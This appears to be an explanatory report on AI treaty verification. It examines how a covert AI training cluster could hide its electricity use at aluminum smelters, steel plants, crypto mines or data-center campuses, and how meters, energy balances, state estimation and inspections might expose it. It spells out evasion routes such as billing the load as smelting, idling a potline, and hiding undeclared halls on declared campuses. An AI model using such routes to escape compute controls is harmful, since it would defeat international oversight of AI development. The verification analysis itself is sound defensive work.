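# Hiding an AI training cluster's electricity use among industrial and shared loads

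## What would have to be hidden, and from whom?

Several proposed international agreements would limit how much computing power anyone may use to train artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Training, which adjusts a model's internal numbers by running it over large amounts of data, takes thousands of specialized chips at the largest scale. Together these chips draw as much electricity as a town or a city, so inspectors could search for undeclared chips by looking for unexplained electricity use. A covert cluster is a group of AI chips run in breach of such an agreement and not declared to its verifiers. Its owner might put it at a host site, a facility whose ordinary electricity use could mask it, such as an aluminum smelter, a steel plant, a military base or an existing data-center campus. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser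 (2026) judged clusters on the seabed a less likely evasion route than underground sites or industrial disguises on land.

A smelter that draws a steady 800 megawatts (MW) uses about as much power as the city of San Diego does on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). If its owner builds a hall of AI chips on the site that draws another 100 MW, including cooling, the site's demand rises by one eighth. In an empty field, the same hall would need its own high-voltage connection. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) points out that even public satellite images show the transmission lines that feed consumers of this size, and gives aluminum smelters as an example. But the smelter already has a line, and if that line has 100 MW to spare, its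 presence doesn't reveal the hall.

### Power, energy and the shape of the load

A megawatt (MW) measures power, the rate at which electricity flows, and a megawatt-hour (MWh) measures energy, the amount that flows over time. A hall drawing a steady 100 MW uses 100 MWh in an hour, 2,400 MWh in a day and 876,000 MWh in a year. Bills and national statistics mostly report energy, while wires, transformers and generators have to be large enough for the peak load.

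Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that large AI data centers use an average of 60–80% of their power capacity because of idle time and maintenance. If 100 MW is the hall's capacity, its annual use would more likely be between 525,000 and 700,000 MWh.

The distinction matters because a training run takes a roughly fixed amount of energy, while the size of the cluster determines how quickly the run uses it. Researchers measure the size of a run by the number of arithmetic steps, called floating-point operations (FLOP). Nvidia's H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022, has a rated speed of 990 trillion FLOP a second. At that speed, and at one kilowatt per chip, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 280 MWh whether it uses a hundred chips or a hundred thousand. The 800 MW smelter uses that much in 21 minutes. A run of 10^27 FLOP takes a thousand times more, about as much as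 the smelter uses in two weeks. No real run reaches the rated speed, so the true figures are higher, often by a factor of two or three. Even so, a single run of around 10^24 FLOP would be too small to notice in a smelter's annual total.

Training also runs day and night. The chips are expensive, and all those in a run work in step on one model, so an operator has good reason to keep them running until the run ends. Teague and colleagues cite the run behind Meta's largest Llama 3 model, which lasted 54 days on 16,384 H100s. It was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times, about once every three hours, but on land an operator can usually restart training within minutes. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes the load a utility would see as high, continuous and flat, with little variation between day and night. Such a load would look odd among offices and shops but ordinary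 among smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines, which also run around the clock.

### How large a cluster?

Chips differ in speed, so proposals measure computing power in H100-equivalents. A cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents can do as many operations per second as 1,000 H100s, whatever chips it contains.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Approximate load | Share of an 800 MW smelter's load | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
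|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 0.01% | 117 days | 320 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 0.1% | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 1.3% | 1.2 days | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 | 150 MW | 19% | 3 hours | 117 days |

The times to 10^24 FLOP come from Scher and colleagues and assume the clusters run at their full rated speed. The last column extends the same arithmetic. Koopmanschap and Barten give the loads of the three smaller clusters, at about one kilowatt per H100-equivalent. The 150 MW figure comes from Teague and colleagues, who allow more power per chip. They start with 70 MW for the chips alone and add the rest of the servers and the network switches. At that rate, the 10,000-chip cluster would draw 15 MW.

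Neither count includes cooling. To estimate a site's total facility power, Epoch AI multiplies the power its computing hardware needs (IT power) by about 1.2 for very large operators such as Google and Amazon, and by 1.4 for most others. A meter at the site boundary would therefore show roughly 180 to 210 MW for the largest cluster in the table.

Newer chips need less power for the same computing. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that computing per watt improved by a factor of 1.34 a year between 2019 and 2025, which cuts the load of a cluster of given capability by about a quarter each year. Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data center in Memphis, needs about 0.85 kilowatts of IT power per H100-equivalent, according to Epoch AI's late-2026 figures. The type of chip matters as much as its age. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, uses Amazon's own Trainium2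 chips, and the estimates in Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) work out at nearly 1.3 kilowatts per H100-equivalent.

Chinese chips need even more power for the same amount of computing. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia has up to 286 MW of IT power, almost a quarter as much as Colossus 2, but only roughly 7% of its computing capacity. A covert cluster of such chips would have to hide about three times the load of one of equal computing capacity with the best American chips.

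The hall beside the smelter could therefore hold from about 50,000 H100-equivalents, with H100s and average cooling, to nearly 100,000, with Colossus 2's hardware and very efficient cooling. It would hold far fewer with Huawei's chips.

This is a modest installation by the standards of late 2026. Epoch AI lists Colossus 2 at 1,246 MW of IT power and 1.475 million H100-equivalents, followed by New Carlisle at 1,037 MW and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 824 MW. Epoch AI expects about four in five of these estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. It also found that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents held that record in September 2024. Such a cluster would now have less than a tenth of the leader's capacity, and a smelter could accommodate it by increasing its load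 by a fifth.

### What the agreements would forbid

The agreement determines how small a cluster the verifier has to find. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is the strictest. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for smaller runs down to 10^22 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The draft would also forbid keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and draw perhaps 16 to 24 kilowatts, about as much as one or two dozen American homes.

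Koopmanschap and Barten collected the limits from eight proposals, four of which give numbers. The ceilings on a single training run range from 10^24 FLOP in the draft treaty to 10^27 in two others, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre. Both also limit speed, in operations per second, and at the H100's rated speed these limits happen to match the rows of the table above. *A Narrow Path* would require a license for clusters of about 100 H100s or more and prohibit clusters above about 10,000. *Keep the Future Human* sets both thresholds ten times higher.

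Enforcing the different proposals would therefore mean detecting electrical loads of very different sizes. Exceeding 10^27 FLOP within a few months would take 100,000 H100-equivalents or more, which would draw hundreds of megawatts once cooling and imperfect efficiency are included. Exceeding 10^24 FLOP would take 100 H100s running at full speed for four months. Their load would be a tenth of a megawatt, which is smaller than the error of an ordinary meter on an 800 MW smelter. Electrical measurements of the smelter as a whole could not enforce the 16-chip limit.

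The limits would also have to come down over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given capability threefold each year. Combined with gains in computing per watt, that would cut the load about fourfold a year, so a capability that takes 100 MW now would take about 25 MW next year and 6 MW the year after. An agreement might slow both trends. The draft treaty bans much of the research that improves algorithms, and a covert cluster built from old chips would not get more computing per watt unless new chips leaked out of the supply chain.

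### Three ways of going unnoticed

A load can escape notice in three ways, which leave different evidence behind.

- Unmetered: the cluster takes power from the grid at a point where no revenue meter counts it. The revenue meter is the one at a customer's grid connection, from which the utility calculates the bill.
- Misattributed: the revenue meter counts every megawatt-hour, but the utility and the statisticians put it down to something else, such as smelting.
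- Off-grid: the cluster runs on on-site generation, electricity produced at the host site itself, which never has to pass through the grid's meter.

Unmetered power is stolen unless the utility is complicit. The theft shows up, if at all, in an energy balance, which compares the electricity supplied to an area with metered use plus estimated losses. Stealing 10 MW leaves a 10 MW gap, which may or may not exceed the uncertainty in the loss estimate.

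The hall at the smelter is a case of misattribution. Its owner pays for the power, the energy balance closes, and every figure in the electrical record is correct, but the use of the power is mislabeled. To catch this, a verifier needs information from outside the electricity system, such as how much aluminum the plant shipped. This looks like the most natural route for an owner who already has a large industrial connection, because it requires no tampering with equipment and no new power plant.

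Off-grid supply keeps the cluster out of the utility's records entirely. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this form of concealment relatively straightforward at any scale. Off-grid supply has also become normal business. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data centers* (2026) reports that the largest data centers proposed in the first half of 2026 still featured fully off-grid generation. A private power plant next to a large electricity user is therefore weak grounds for suspicion. But a verifier can look for the plant's fuel supply, or for the large area of land that solar panels or wind turbines need.

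### Who is looking, and with what access

A covert cluster may have to escape two kinds of search. Scher and colleagues distinguish the domestic search, in which each government finds the chips on its own territory, from the international one, in which other governments check that the domestic search was honest. A company hiding a cluster from its own government faces an authority that can demand the utility's data and send the police. A government hiding one from a treaty partner may control the utility, the statistics office and the smelter, so the same evidence is worth much less because the suspect supplies it. A foreign verifier's options depend on which of four levels of access it has.

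With satellites only, the verifier depends on national technical means, the satellites and other sensors that a state uses without help from the inspected state. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellite images reliably reveal data centers above about 10 MW. They rely on a single test of an image classifier by Joshua Clymer, which found every facility above that size and missed all four below it. Nobody had tried to disguise those data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that active concealment could hide clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, a range that includes the hall at the smelter.

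Published statistics combine electricity and industrial output figures by country, region or sector, and rarely cover a single site. The United States has the largest AI data centers, but its government does not yet comprehensively measure how much electricity data centers use. The federal Energy Information Administration (EIA) began with voluntary pilot studies, for which it identified 196 companies in three regions (EIA, 2026). On November 27, 2026, it proposed an annual survey of every data center with at least 1 MW of IT capacity, about 1,400 of them. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that the agency would publish the results only in aggregate. The survey would not go to smelters, and the owner of a covert cluster would not complete it.

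Utility records show the load of individual customers, often hour by hour. Scher and colleagues rate power monitoring as very useful to international verifiers for clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents and above, but do not count on it at 1,000 or below. One reason is that a smaller covert cluster produces the same reading as many more innocent facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. These counts exclude factories and cryptocurrency mines with equally flat loads. Getting the records also requires the utility's cooperation, which a hostile government can refuse or corrupt.

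Inspectors can enter a site on a routine visit or in a challenge inspection, which one party may demand at short notice for a site it suspects. Scher and colleagues write that a large data center is immediately recognizable from the inside by its server racks and cooling equipment. They suggest that inspectors might visit all aluminum smelters to make sure that nobody has converted them into secret data centers. Under their timetable, verifiers would investigate every site with especially high or anomalous power consumption, including smelters and desalination plants, within about ten days of the agreement's start.

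## Which sites already draw enough power to mask a cluster?

Scher and colleagues single out aluminum smelters, which need a lot of power and need it continuously. A smelter makes metal by passing a direct current through cells, called pots, that hold alumina dissolved in molten salt. Hundreds of pots are connected in series to form a potline, so the same current runs through all of them. The operator has to keep the potline running because the contents of the pots solidify if the power stays off for more than a few hours. According to research by the American energy-security group SAFE, summarized in *Strategic Loads* (Seo 2026), smelting takes 13 to 16 MWh per tonne of aluminum, and restarting an idled potline takes months.

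Aluminum smelters draw a large load that hardly changes. Alcoa (2025) contracted for 240 MW for its working smelter at Massena, New York. A smelter at Hawesville, Kentucky, which closed in 2022, reportedly drew about 480 MW around the clock, according to Data Center Frontier's *TeraWulf’s $19B Anthropic Lease Puts Its Brownfield AI Strategy to the Test*. S&P Global quotes a figure of about 11 million MWh a year for a single smelter, roughly Boston's annual use. That is an average of about 1,250 MW, which only very large plants reach. A 100 MW hall of AI chips would raise the Massena smelter's load by about 42%, but a 1,250 MW plant's by only 8%.

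### Flat loads and erratic ones

A smelter's load is nearly flat on an hourly chart, and so is the load of a long training run. Together they look like a single flat load at a higher level. An analyst with records from before the cluster started may see the step up, but one who starts looking later can't detect the cluster from the shape of the load.

An electric-arc steel plant works in batches. Electrodes melt each load of scrap with an electric arc, and the power draw fluctuates from second to second as the pieces melt and collapse. The furnace then draws almost no power while workers pour the steel and load the next batch. A furnace that melts 150 tonnes at a typical 400 kilowatt-hours per tonne uses 60 MWh per batch. If melting takes 40 minutes, the furnace averages 90 MW while melting.

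Suppose the plant melts 26 batches a day and the owner adds a covert cluster that draws 10 MW. The cluster uses 240 MWh a day, as much as four extra batches. On a monthly bill, that could look like higher steel output. But the cluster keeps drawing power while the furnace is idle, so readings taken every few minutes would show the load 10 MW higher than before during each pause. Even hourly readings would show it during a maintenance shutdown. A verifier can rarely make this check at a smelter, because smelters rarely stop.

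Chlorine plants, like smelters, run direct current through long rows of cells, but on a smaller scale. They use roughly 2.5 MWh per tonne, so a plant that makes 300,000 tonnes a year averages about 85 MW. Their operators can turn the current down much more easily than smelter operators can, and some do so when electricity is expensive. Chip factories run pumps, ventilation and process equipment day and night, and a large one can draw 100 MW or more. They also have big chilled-water plants, so a cluster's cooling would look less out of place there than at a smelter.

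Cryptocurrency mines are already halls full of computers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an EIA count of 137 mining sites in the United States with an estimated combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW per site. The largest have up to 500 MW. Miners generally run at full power but often switch off within minutes when the power price jumps. If part of a mine's load stayed on through every such cut, the verifier would have a reason to ask what that power was used for.

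| Host site | Approximate load | Usual shape | How a steady added load would look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminum smelter | 240 to 1,250 MW | Nearly flat | A higher flat line |
| Arc-furnace steel plant | 50 to 200 MW | Large swings within each hour | Load no longer falls as far in pauses |
| Chlorine plant | Tens of MW to 200 MW | Flat, with some planned reductions | A higher minimum |
| Chip factory | Tens of MW to several hundred | Nearly flat | A higher flat line |
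| Cryptocurrency mine | 75 MW on average in the US, up to 500 MW | Flat, with sudden cuts | A remainder that stays on during cuts |
| Hyperscale campus | Hundreds of MW to over 1,000 MW | Flat for training, a daily wave for serving users | More of the same |

The ranges for steel, chlorine and chips are rough engineering values. If a verifier sees only monthly totals, a steel plant may mask a cluster as well as a smelter does, because the steel plant's output rises and falls with the market. If the verifier has readings every few minutes, the steel plant is a much less likely hiding place.

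### How many innocent sites look the same?

The look-alike population, meaning the innocent facilities that produce the same reading as a covert cluster, is large for a flat load of 10 MW. In a 2023 study, Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated that 335 to 1,325 data centers were above that size (70% confidence interval). Koopmanschap and Barten think this is probably an undercount, because it misses many Chinese facilities and many data centers that companies run for their own use. The estimate is also three years old, and the industry has been building quickly. It covers only data centers, so it leaves out mines and factories, to which Koopmanschap and Barten add the larger hospital and university campuses. They conclude that a utility can see a 10 MW load but cannot tell from its size that it belongs to AI chips.

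One inspection team making two visits a week would need between three and thirteen years to visit the data centers alone. Visiting them all within the ten days that Scher and colleagues allow would require between 34 and 133 visits a day. So at 10 MW, electricity records can produce a list of candidates, but some other method has to shorten it before inspections begin.

Smelters are a much smaller group. Seo counts only five still operating in the United States, and inspectors could visit all of them in a week or two. China, however, produces about 60% of the world's primary aluminum, which totals a little over 70 million tonnes a year. At 13 to 16 MWh per tonne, its smelters draw roughly 65,000 to 80,000 MW on average. One percent of that would run three or four clusters of 100,000 H100s each, including cooling.

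### What a smelter's connection can carry

Two closed American smelters are openly becoming data centers. The plans for both show how much electrical equipment a new owner inherits and how much it still has to build.

Century Aluminum sold the Hawesville site in February 2026 to TeraWulf, a company that builds and runs data centers. In July, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, leased the future campus for 20 years. TeraWulf put the maximum demand at 482 MW in an energy plan filed with Kentucky in August, with the power delivered over the five 161-kilovolt circuits that used to serve the smelter. That is almost exactly what the smelter drew. The delivery point still has the code "BREC.Century" in the regional electricity market, after the smelter's former owner, so anyone who classified large loads by such codes would still count this one as an aluminum smelter.

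Most of the site, apart from the grid connection, will be new. TeraWulf expects to spend $3.5–4.0 billion on buildings and permanent infrastructure and to employ 800 to 1,000 construction workers, and Anthropic is to add about $10 billion of computing equipment. The first phase should open in the second half of 2027 and the rest by early 2028, according to Techzine's *TeraWulf signs AI mega-deal with Anthropic*. The site would then be fully running about two years after its purchase, even with the power lines already there.

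The other site is Alcoa's Massena East, where a smelter ran from 1958 to 2014. The bitcoin company New York Digital Investment Group (NYDIG) has a mine in the old plant and wants to build a 635 MW data-center campus beside it. The Chinese news site ifeng's *美国制造业最大对手，出现了* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the existing facilities can supply up to 435 MW and that NYDIG has requested another 200 MW.

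In its *Application for Site Plan Review and Minor Subdivision Approval* (2026), NYDIG told the town that the existing substation supports a load of only 172 megavolt-amperes, which is at most 172 MW, through transformers that General Electric made in 1958. The 435 MW figure is the capacity of a new substation that NYDIG has yet to build, with three main transformers and a spare. The lower figure also fits the closed smelter's annual capacity of 84,000 tonnes, reported by 凤凰网. At Seo's rates, producing that much aluminum takes an average of 125 to 155 MW.

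So each connection can carry a data center about as large as the smelter it once served. Anything bigger leaves public records. The request for 200 MW more at Massena entered the New York grid operator's public queue on October 21, 2025, more than five months before NYDIG applied to the town. Infrasure's *Massena Development LLC Power Allocation (NYISO-1751)*, a summary generated automatically from the queue, wrongly describes the request as a generation project. NYDIG also plans three buildings with a combined footprint of about 1.45 million square feet, and 316 diesel generators. By September 2026, the project had drawn so many residents to a town meeting that some had to stand outside, according to New York Almanack's *Officials Clear Path for Controversial Massena Data Center* (2026).

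A cryptocurrency mine on Seneca Lake, also in New York, followed a similar course. Its owner, formerly Greenidge Generation, wants to turn it into a data center and has requested another 200 MW from the grid. Misdary (2026), in *Upstate NY crypto mine seeks to become data center*, found the request in the grid operator's public records when the state's environmental regulator said it had received no new application about the change of use.

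These projects are poor evidence about concealment because none of the owners was trying to hide. A government hiding a cluster would hold no town meeting and might keep the grid queue secret. The bitcoin mine at Massena is closer to the case that should worry a verifier. New York Almanack reports that the mine has grown to more than four times its original 2017 size. It grew inside the former smelter, where the old substation is still in place.

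The same substitution could happen inside a working smelter. If the owner of an 800 MW plant with four equal potlines idled one, a cluster could use the freed 200 MW without changing the total load the utility sees. The plant would, however, ship a quarter less aluminum.

### Would an owner have a reason to switch?

Data centers can pay much more for electricity than smelters can. Seo reports that a new American smelter needs decades of power at about $40 per MWh, while data centers have shown they can operate at around $115. The average American industrial customer paid $81 in 2024. S&P Global reports a similar comparison from Alcoa's chief financial officer, Molly Beerman, who said the company looks for $30 to $40 while data centers pay more than $100.

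For a 100 MW load running all year, the gap between $40 and $115 per MWh is about $66 million, which is a strong incentive to convert openly. It matters less to someone building a covert cluster, whose main expense is chips. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, 50,000 H100s cost nearly $1.6 billion, while a year of power for the 100 MW hall that holds them costs about $100 million even at the higher rate. An evader can afford data-center electricity prices, so a verifier can't assume the cluster will be where power is cheapest.

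The price gap does change which sites resemble a cluster. Alcoa has been trying to sell ten former smelter sites in the United States, according to Bloomberg Law's *Alcoa Is Close to a Deal to Sell Smelter Site* (2026). When a smelter closes and computers appear on its old grid connection, the most likely explanation is commercial. Each such conversion also replaces an industrial site that could mask a cluster with a data-center campus that may mask one better.

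### An undeclared hall on a declared campus

A smelter draws enough power to mask a cluster's electricity use, but it has no ordinary need for server racks or truckloads of AI chips. A data-center campus needs the power, the racks and the chips, along with large cooling plants and engineers who know how to run this equipment. At a campus as large as Colossus 2, a 10 MW cluster would be less than 1% of the IT power.

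The draft treaty would put the declared chips on such a campus under monitoring, so an evader would need a hall that inspectors do not know about or believe contains something harmless, such as storage or ordinary cloud servers. Such harmless halls would exist. Koopmanschap and Barten, for example, do not expect verifiers to track general-purpose processors or consumer graphics chips.

Comparing the campus's meter with its declared equipment would reveal only large discrepancies. A campus might declare 800 MW of IT power, all of it in use, and draw 1,000 MW at the boundary, an unremarkable ratio of 1.25. If the cooling is efficient and the true ratio is 1.20, the declared halls account for only 960 MW. The remaining 40 MW could supply and cool about 22,000 H100s, or nearly 40,000 H100-equivalents with hardware like that of Colossus 2. Idle capacity could hide an even larger load. At the 60–80%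 average use that Epoch AI estimates, a campus with a 1,000 MW connection has 200 to 400 MW unused at a typical moment.

Nuclear inspectors face a similar difficulty, which they address through design information verification. A state gives the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) the layout of each declared nuclear facility, and inspectors go through the building to check that it matches. They can repeat the check throughout the facility's life. Originally, a state could wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrived to submit the design. After Iraq's secret nuclear program was discovered in 1991, the IAEA's board asked states to submit designs as soon as they decide to build, while inspectors can still see what goes behind the walls.

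On a data-center campus, the equivalent declaration would list every building, including those without AI chips, and give the rating of each transformer, feeder and cooling plant. Inspectors would follow the cables and pipes from the substation to the halls and ask about any that led somewhere undeclared. They could then meter each hall's feeder and compare supply with equipment building by building, instead of relying on one ratio for the whole campus, so a mismatch would point to a particular building.

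The two smelter conversions illustrate the questions a verifier would face. NYDIG rates its three planned buildings at 160, 160 and 128 MW, a total of 448 MW, on a 635 MW campus. If those ratings cover only computing equipment, Epoch AI's usual factor of 1.4 for cooling and other overhead brings the total to 627 MW, which explains almost all of the difference. A verifier would have to confirm this, because the 187 MW difference is also about what a cluster of 100,000 H100s draws with its cooling. At Hawesville, TeraWulf told Kentucky's attorney general that the buildings would have about 370 MW of computing capacity, while Techzine reports about 401 MW. The 31 MW difference would power some 20,000 H100s. It probably reflects a revised design or a different definition, and inspectors would find many such mismatches at honest sites.

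Data center operators replace chips every few years, often with hardware that draws more power per rack, and then rebuild the electrical and cooling systems to suit. Design information for a data center goes out of date sooner than it does for a reactor, so inspectors would have to return after each refit.

Existing arrangements with utilities do not give anyone the access this requires. At Hawesville, the electricity supplier owns the meters and may enter the premises to service its equipment, but the contract's definition of the premises excludes the data center itself. An AI agreement would have to create the right to go inside. It would also have to extend that right to sites that declare no AI chips, because an owner who hides a cluster in a potline building would not submit a design for it. The smelter visits that Scher and colleagues suggest would cover such sites.

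## How much extra load can meters and grid statistics detect?

A verifier who has no right to enter a site has to judge it from electrical readings at its boundary and beyond. The closest reading comes from the revenue meter, which is accurate at a large factory because both the utility and the customer have money at stake. At $40 per MWh, a 1% error on an 800 MW smelter would change the bill by nearly $3 million a year.

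### One meter

The American standard for electricity meters, ANSI C12.20, has accuracy classes 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, and the international standard, IEC 62053-22, has similar ones. The class number is the largest error the standard allows over most of the meter's working range, as a percentage of the reading. Large connections commonly use class 0.2, so the true load on a 1,000 MW connection could be up to 2 MW above or below the reading.

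No meter can take the full current and voltage of such a connection directly, so instrument transformers first scale both down, and each transformer has its own accuracy class. The international standard, IEC 61869, includes a 0.2 class, while American utilities have traditionally used a 0.3 class and now also have a 0.15 class. With class 0.2 equipment throughout, the meter, the current transformer and the voltage transformer could each be wrong by 2 MW. If all three errors were in the same direction, they would total 6 MW. Independent errors partly cancel, so engineers combine them as the square root of the sum of their squares, which here is about 3.5 MW.

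That much power would run and cool roughly 1,700 H100s. At full speed they would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about a week. Their load could still be detectable even though it is within the meter's margin of error, because the meter records their electricity and its error changes little from month to month. If it reads 0.2% high this year, it will probably read about 0.2% high next year, and comparing the two years cancels most of the error. A verifier with old records can therefore detect a change smaller than the accuracy class suggests.

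The variation in the factory's own load usually matters more. Suppose a smelter's daily average load typically differs by 4 MW from its mean of 800 MW. A 100 MW hall would add 25 times that variation, and anyone with the earlier records would see it at once. A 10 MW cluster would add two and a half times the variation, which would look odd if it lasted for weeks. A 1 MW cluster uses less power than a single large modern smelting pot, so it would be hard to distinguish from the changes in load caused by ordinary pot repairs. If the owner installed the chips over a year, the records would show a gradual rise instead of a step, much like a plant increasing its output.

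Koopmanschap and Barten reach a similar ranking for power monitoring in general. They judge that, if nobody is hiding the chips, it works for 100,000 H100-equivalents, works partly for 10,000 and 1,000, and fails for 100. Against active concealment, they expect it to work only partly for 100,000 and to fail for the smaller numbers.

### The energy balance

To find a cluster on unmetered power, a utility can draw up an energy balance. The electricity it can't account for is the residual:

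Residual = generation + imports − exports − metered sales − estimated losses

Generation is the electricity that power plants deliver to the grid, excluding what the plants use themselves. Imports and exports flow over the lines that cross the area's boundary. On an international line, each country often has its own meter, so a foreign verifier may be able to get the flow data from the neighboring country. Metered sales are the sum of all revenue meter readings over the same period. A utility that reads its meters on different days of the month has to correct for the dates, and it has to estimate small authorized uses without meters, such as some street lights.

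Losses are the electricity that turns into heat in wires and transformers, about 5% of supply in the United States. Engineers calculate them from a model of the equipment and its loading, rather than measuring them directly across a whole network. The result is sensitive to the loading because the heat in a wire rises with the square of the current, so a 10% increase in current raises the wire's losses by 21%.

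A residual near zero means the terms balance. A large positive residual means that some electricity went somewhere the utility can't identify, or that one of the terms is wrong. The size at which a residual becomes meaningful depends on how the errors in the terms combine.

Take a region with a supply of 10 gigawatts (10,000 MW), of which customers receive 9,500 MW and losses take 500 MW. For simplicity, let the customers have 95 connections of 100 MW each, with meters that are typically wrong by 0.2%, or 0.2 MW. If the errors are independent, some meters read high and others low, and the error of the sum grows only with the square root of the number of meters:

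0.2 MW × √95 ≈ 2 MW

The combined error is 0.02% of sales, a tenth of a single meter's relative error. In general, the combined reading of N equal meters with independent errors has a relative error √N times smaller than one meter's. On the supply side, the same kind of meter at 20 power plants of 500 MW each would add about 4.5 MW of uncertainty.

Meter errors don't cancel when they share a cause. A manufacturer may have calibrated a whole batch of meters against a faulty reference, and old mechanical meters tend to run slow as their bearings wear. If all 95 customer meters read 0.2% low, the region's recorded sales are 19 MW too low, and adding more meters from the same batch wouldn't reduce the error.

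The loss estimate is even less certain. Suppose the operator puts losses at 5% of supply, accurate to within half a percentage point. This requires knowing losses to within a tenth of their size, and it still leaves 50 MW in doubt.

| Source of error in the 10 GW region | Uncertainty in the residual |
|---|---|
| Customer meters, independent errors of 0.2% | 2 MW |
| Power plant meters, independent errors of 0.2% | 4.5 MW |
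| Customer meters, shared bias of 0.2% | 19 MW |
| Losses, half a percentage point of supply | 50 MW |
| All four combined | About 54 MW |

Perfect meters would reduce the total uncertainty only from 54 MW to 50 MW. A stolen load of 10 MW would be well within that uncertainty, and even a 100 MW gap would not be conclusive evidence of theft. If the loss estimate has a standard deviation of 50 MW, its errors alone would produce a gap of 100 MW or more in about one region in 44. A verifier who checked 100 such regions would expect to find a gap that large in two or three of them, even if none contained a covert cluster.

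If the loss estimate is wrong in the same way every month, repeating the balance will not remove the error. Comparing months can help because the constant part of the error cancels out, which makes a new 100 MW gap easier to detect than an old one. The comparison still has to allow for season and demand, which change the losses.

Measuring a smaller area helps more. If losses are uncertain by half a percentage point, the uncertainty at a substation supplying 200 MW is only 1 MW, and a 10 MW theft would be ten times that. Utilities looking for illegal cryptocurrency mines also narrow the area they measure. But the utility needs a meter at every substation, and the verifier needs access to the readings, which a region's published totals don't include.

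### Why a paid bill closes the account

The table shows how the balance changes when a covert cluster adds 100 MW of load in the same region, whether that load is unmetered, misattributed or off-grid. It omits the few extra megawatts of losses.

| Case | Supply from the grid (MW) | Metered sales (MW) | Estimated losses (MW) | Residual (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cluster | 10,000 | 9,500 | 500 | 0 |
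| Unmetered cluster | 10,100 | 9,500 | 500 | 100 |
| Metered cluster, billed as smelting | 10,100 | 9,600 | 500 | 0 |
| Cluster with its own power plant | 10,000 | 9,500 | 500 | 0 |

In the third case, supply and sales rise by the same amount, so the residual stays at zero no matter how accurate the meters are. A balance drawn around a smaller area, even just the smelter's own substation, would also leave no residual, because the power did go to the smelter's owner.

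A government or a large company with an industrial connection has little reason to steal electricity, so an electricity balance with no unexplained losses should hardly reduce a verifier's suspicion of either.

### Can state estimation find inconsistent readings?

Grid operators run a more detailed comparison, called state estimation, every few minutes. It uses readings from sensors at many points on the high-voltage network, which are related by the laws of electric circuits. For example, the power flowing into a substation must equal the power flowing out plus a small loss. State estimation uses these relations to calculate the voltages across the network that best fit all the readings at once.

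The usual method minimizes the sum

J = Σ [(zᵢ − hᵢ) / σᵢ]²

Here zᵢ is a sensor's reading, hᵢ is the value it should have under the estimated voltages, and σᵢ is the sensor's typical error. More accurate sensors have a smaller σᵢ, so their readings count for more. With m readings and n unknown voltages and angles, J should average about m − n if the sensors have only ordinary errors. If J is much larger, the readings don't fit the estimate, and the software sets aside the reading that disagrees most with the rest, relative to its expected error.

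Suppose 500 MW enters a substation on one line and the three outgoing lines read 200, 150 and 130 MW. The outgoing lines total 480 MW, so 20 MW is missing. If each reading is typically wrong by 1%, the combined error is typically about 5.7 MW, and metering errors alone would produce a 20 MW gap less than one time in a thousand.

These four readings can't show where the fault is, so the operator needs more, such as one from the far end of each line. If the line that read 130 MW delivers 148 MW at its far end, its first sensor was faulty. If the readings from both ends of every line agree, power is leaving the substation by a route without a sensor, and the operator should send someone to look.

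The method cannot detect a sensor's error when no other sensor can help determine the same flow, so the error carries into the estimate. Most estimators also stop at the high-voltage network and treat everything below a substation as one load, which would include a 10 MW cluster on a local line. If a hostile government controls all the readings, it can supply false ones that are consistent with each other. A foreign verifier would want at least a few sensors of its own, placed where any false figures would have to agree with their readings.

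None of this affects a cluster whose load is attributed to another user. State estimation would show the 800 MW smelter now drawing 900 MW, and all the readings would be consistent. Data from grid operators' sensors that record many times a second might help identify the load.

### What do published statistics show?

A verifier without access to meters or control rooms has to use public figures. A load of 100 MW running all year uses 876,000 megawatt-hours, or 0.876 terawatt-hours (TWh). The table compares this with several annual totals. The state and provincial figures are rough recent values.

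| Annual total | Electricity | Share taken by a 100 MW load |
|---|---|---|
| China, all uses | Just over 10,000 TWh | 0.009% |
| United States, generation | About 4,390 TWh | 0.02% |
| Guangdong province | About 900 TWh | 0.1% |
| China's aluminum smelters | 570–700 TWh | 0.13–0.15% |
| US data centers, 2023 | 176 TWh | 0.5% |
| Qinghai province | About 100 TWh | 0.9% |
| Kentucky | About 75 TWh | 1.2% |

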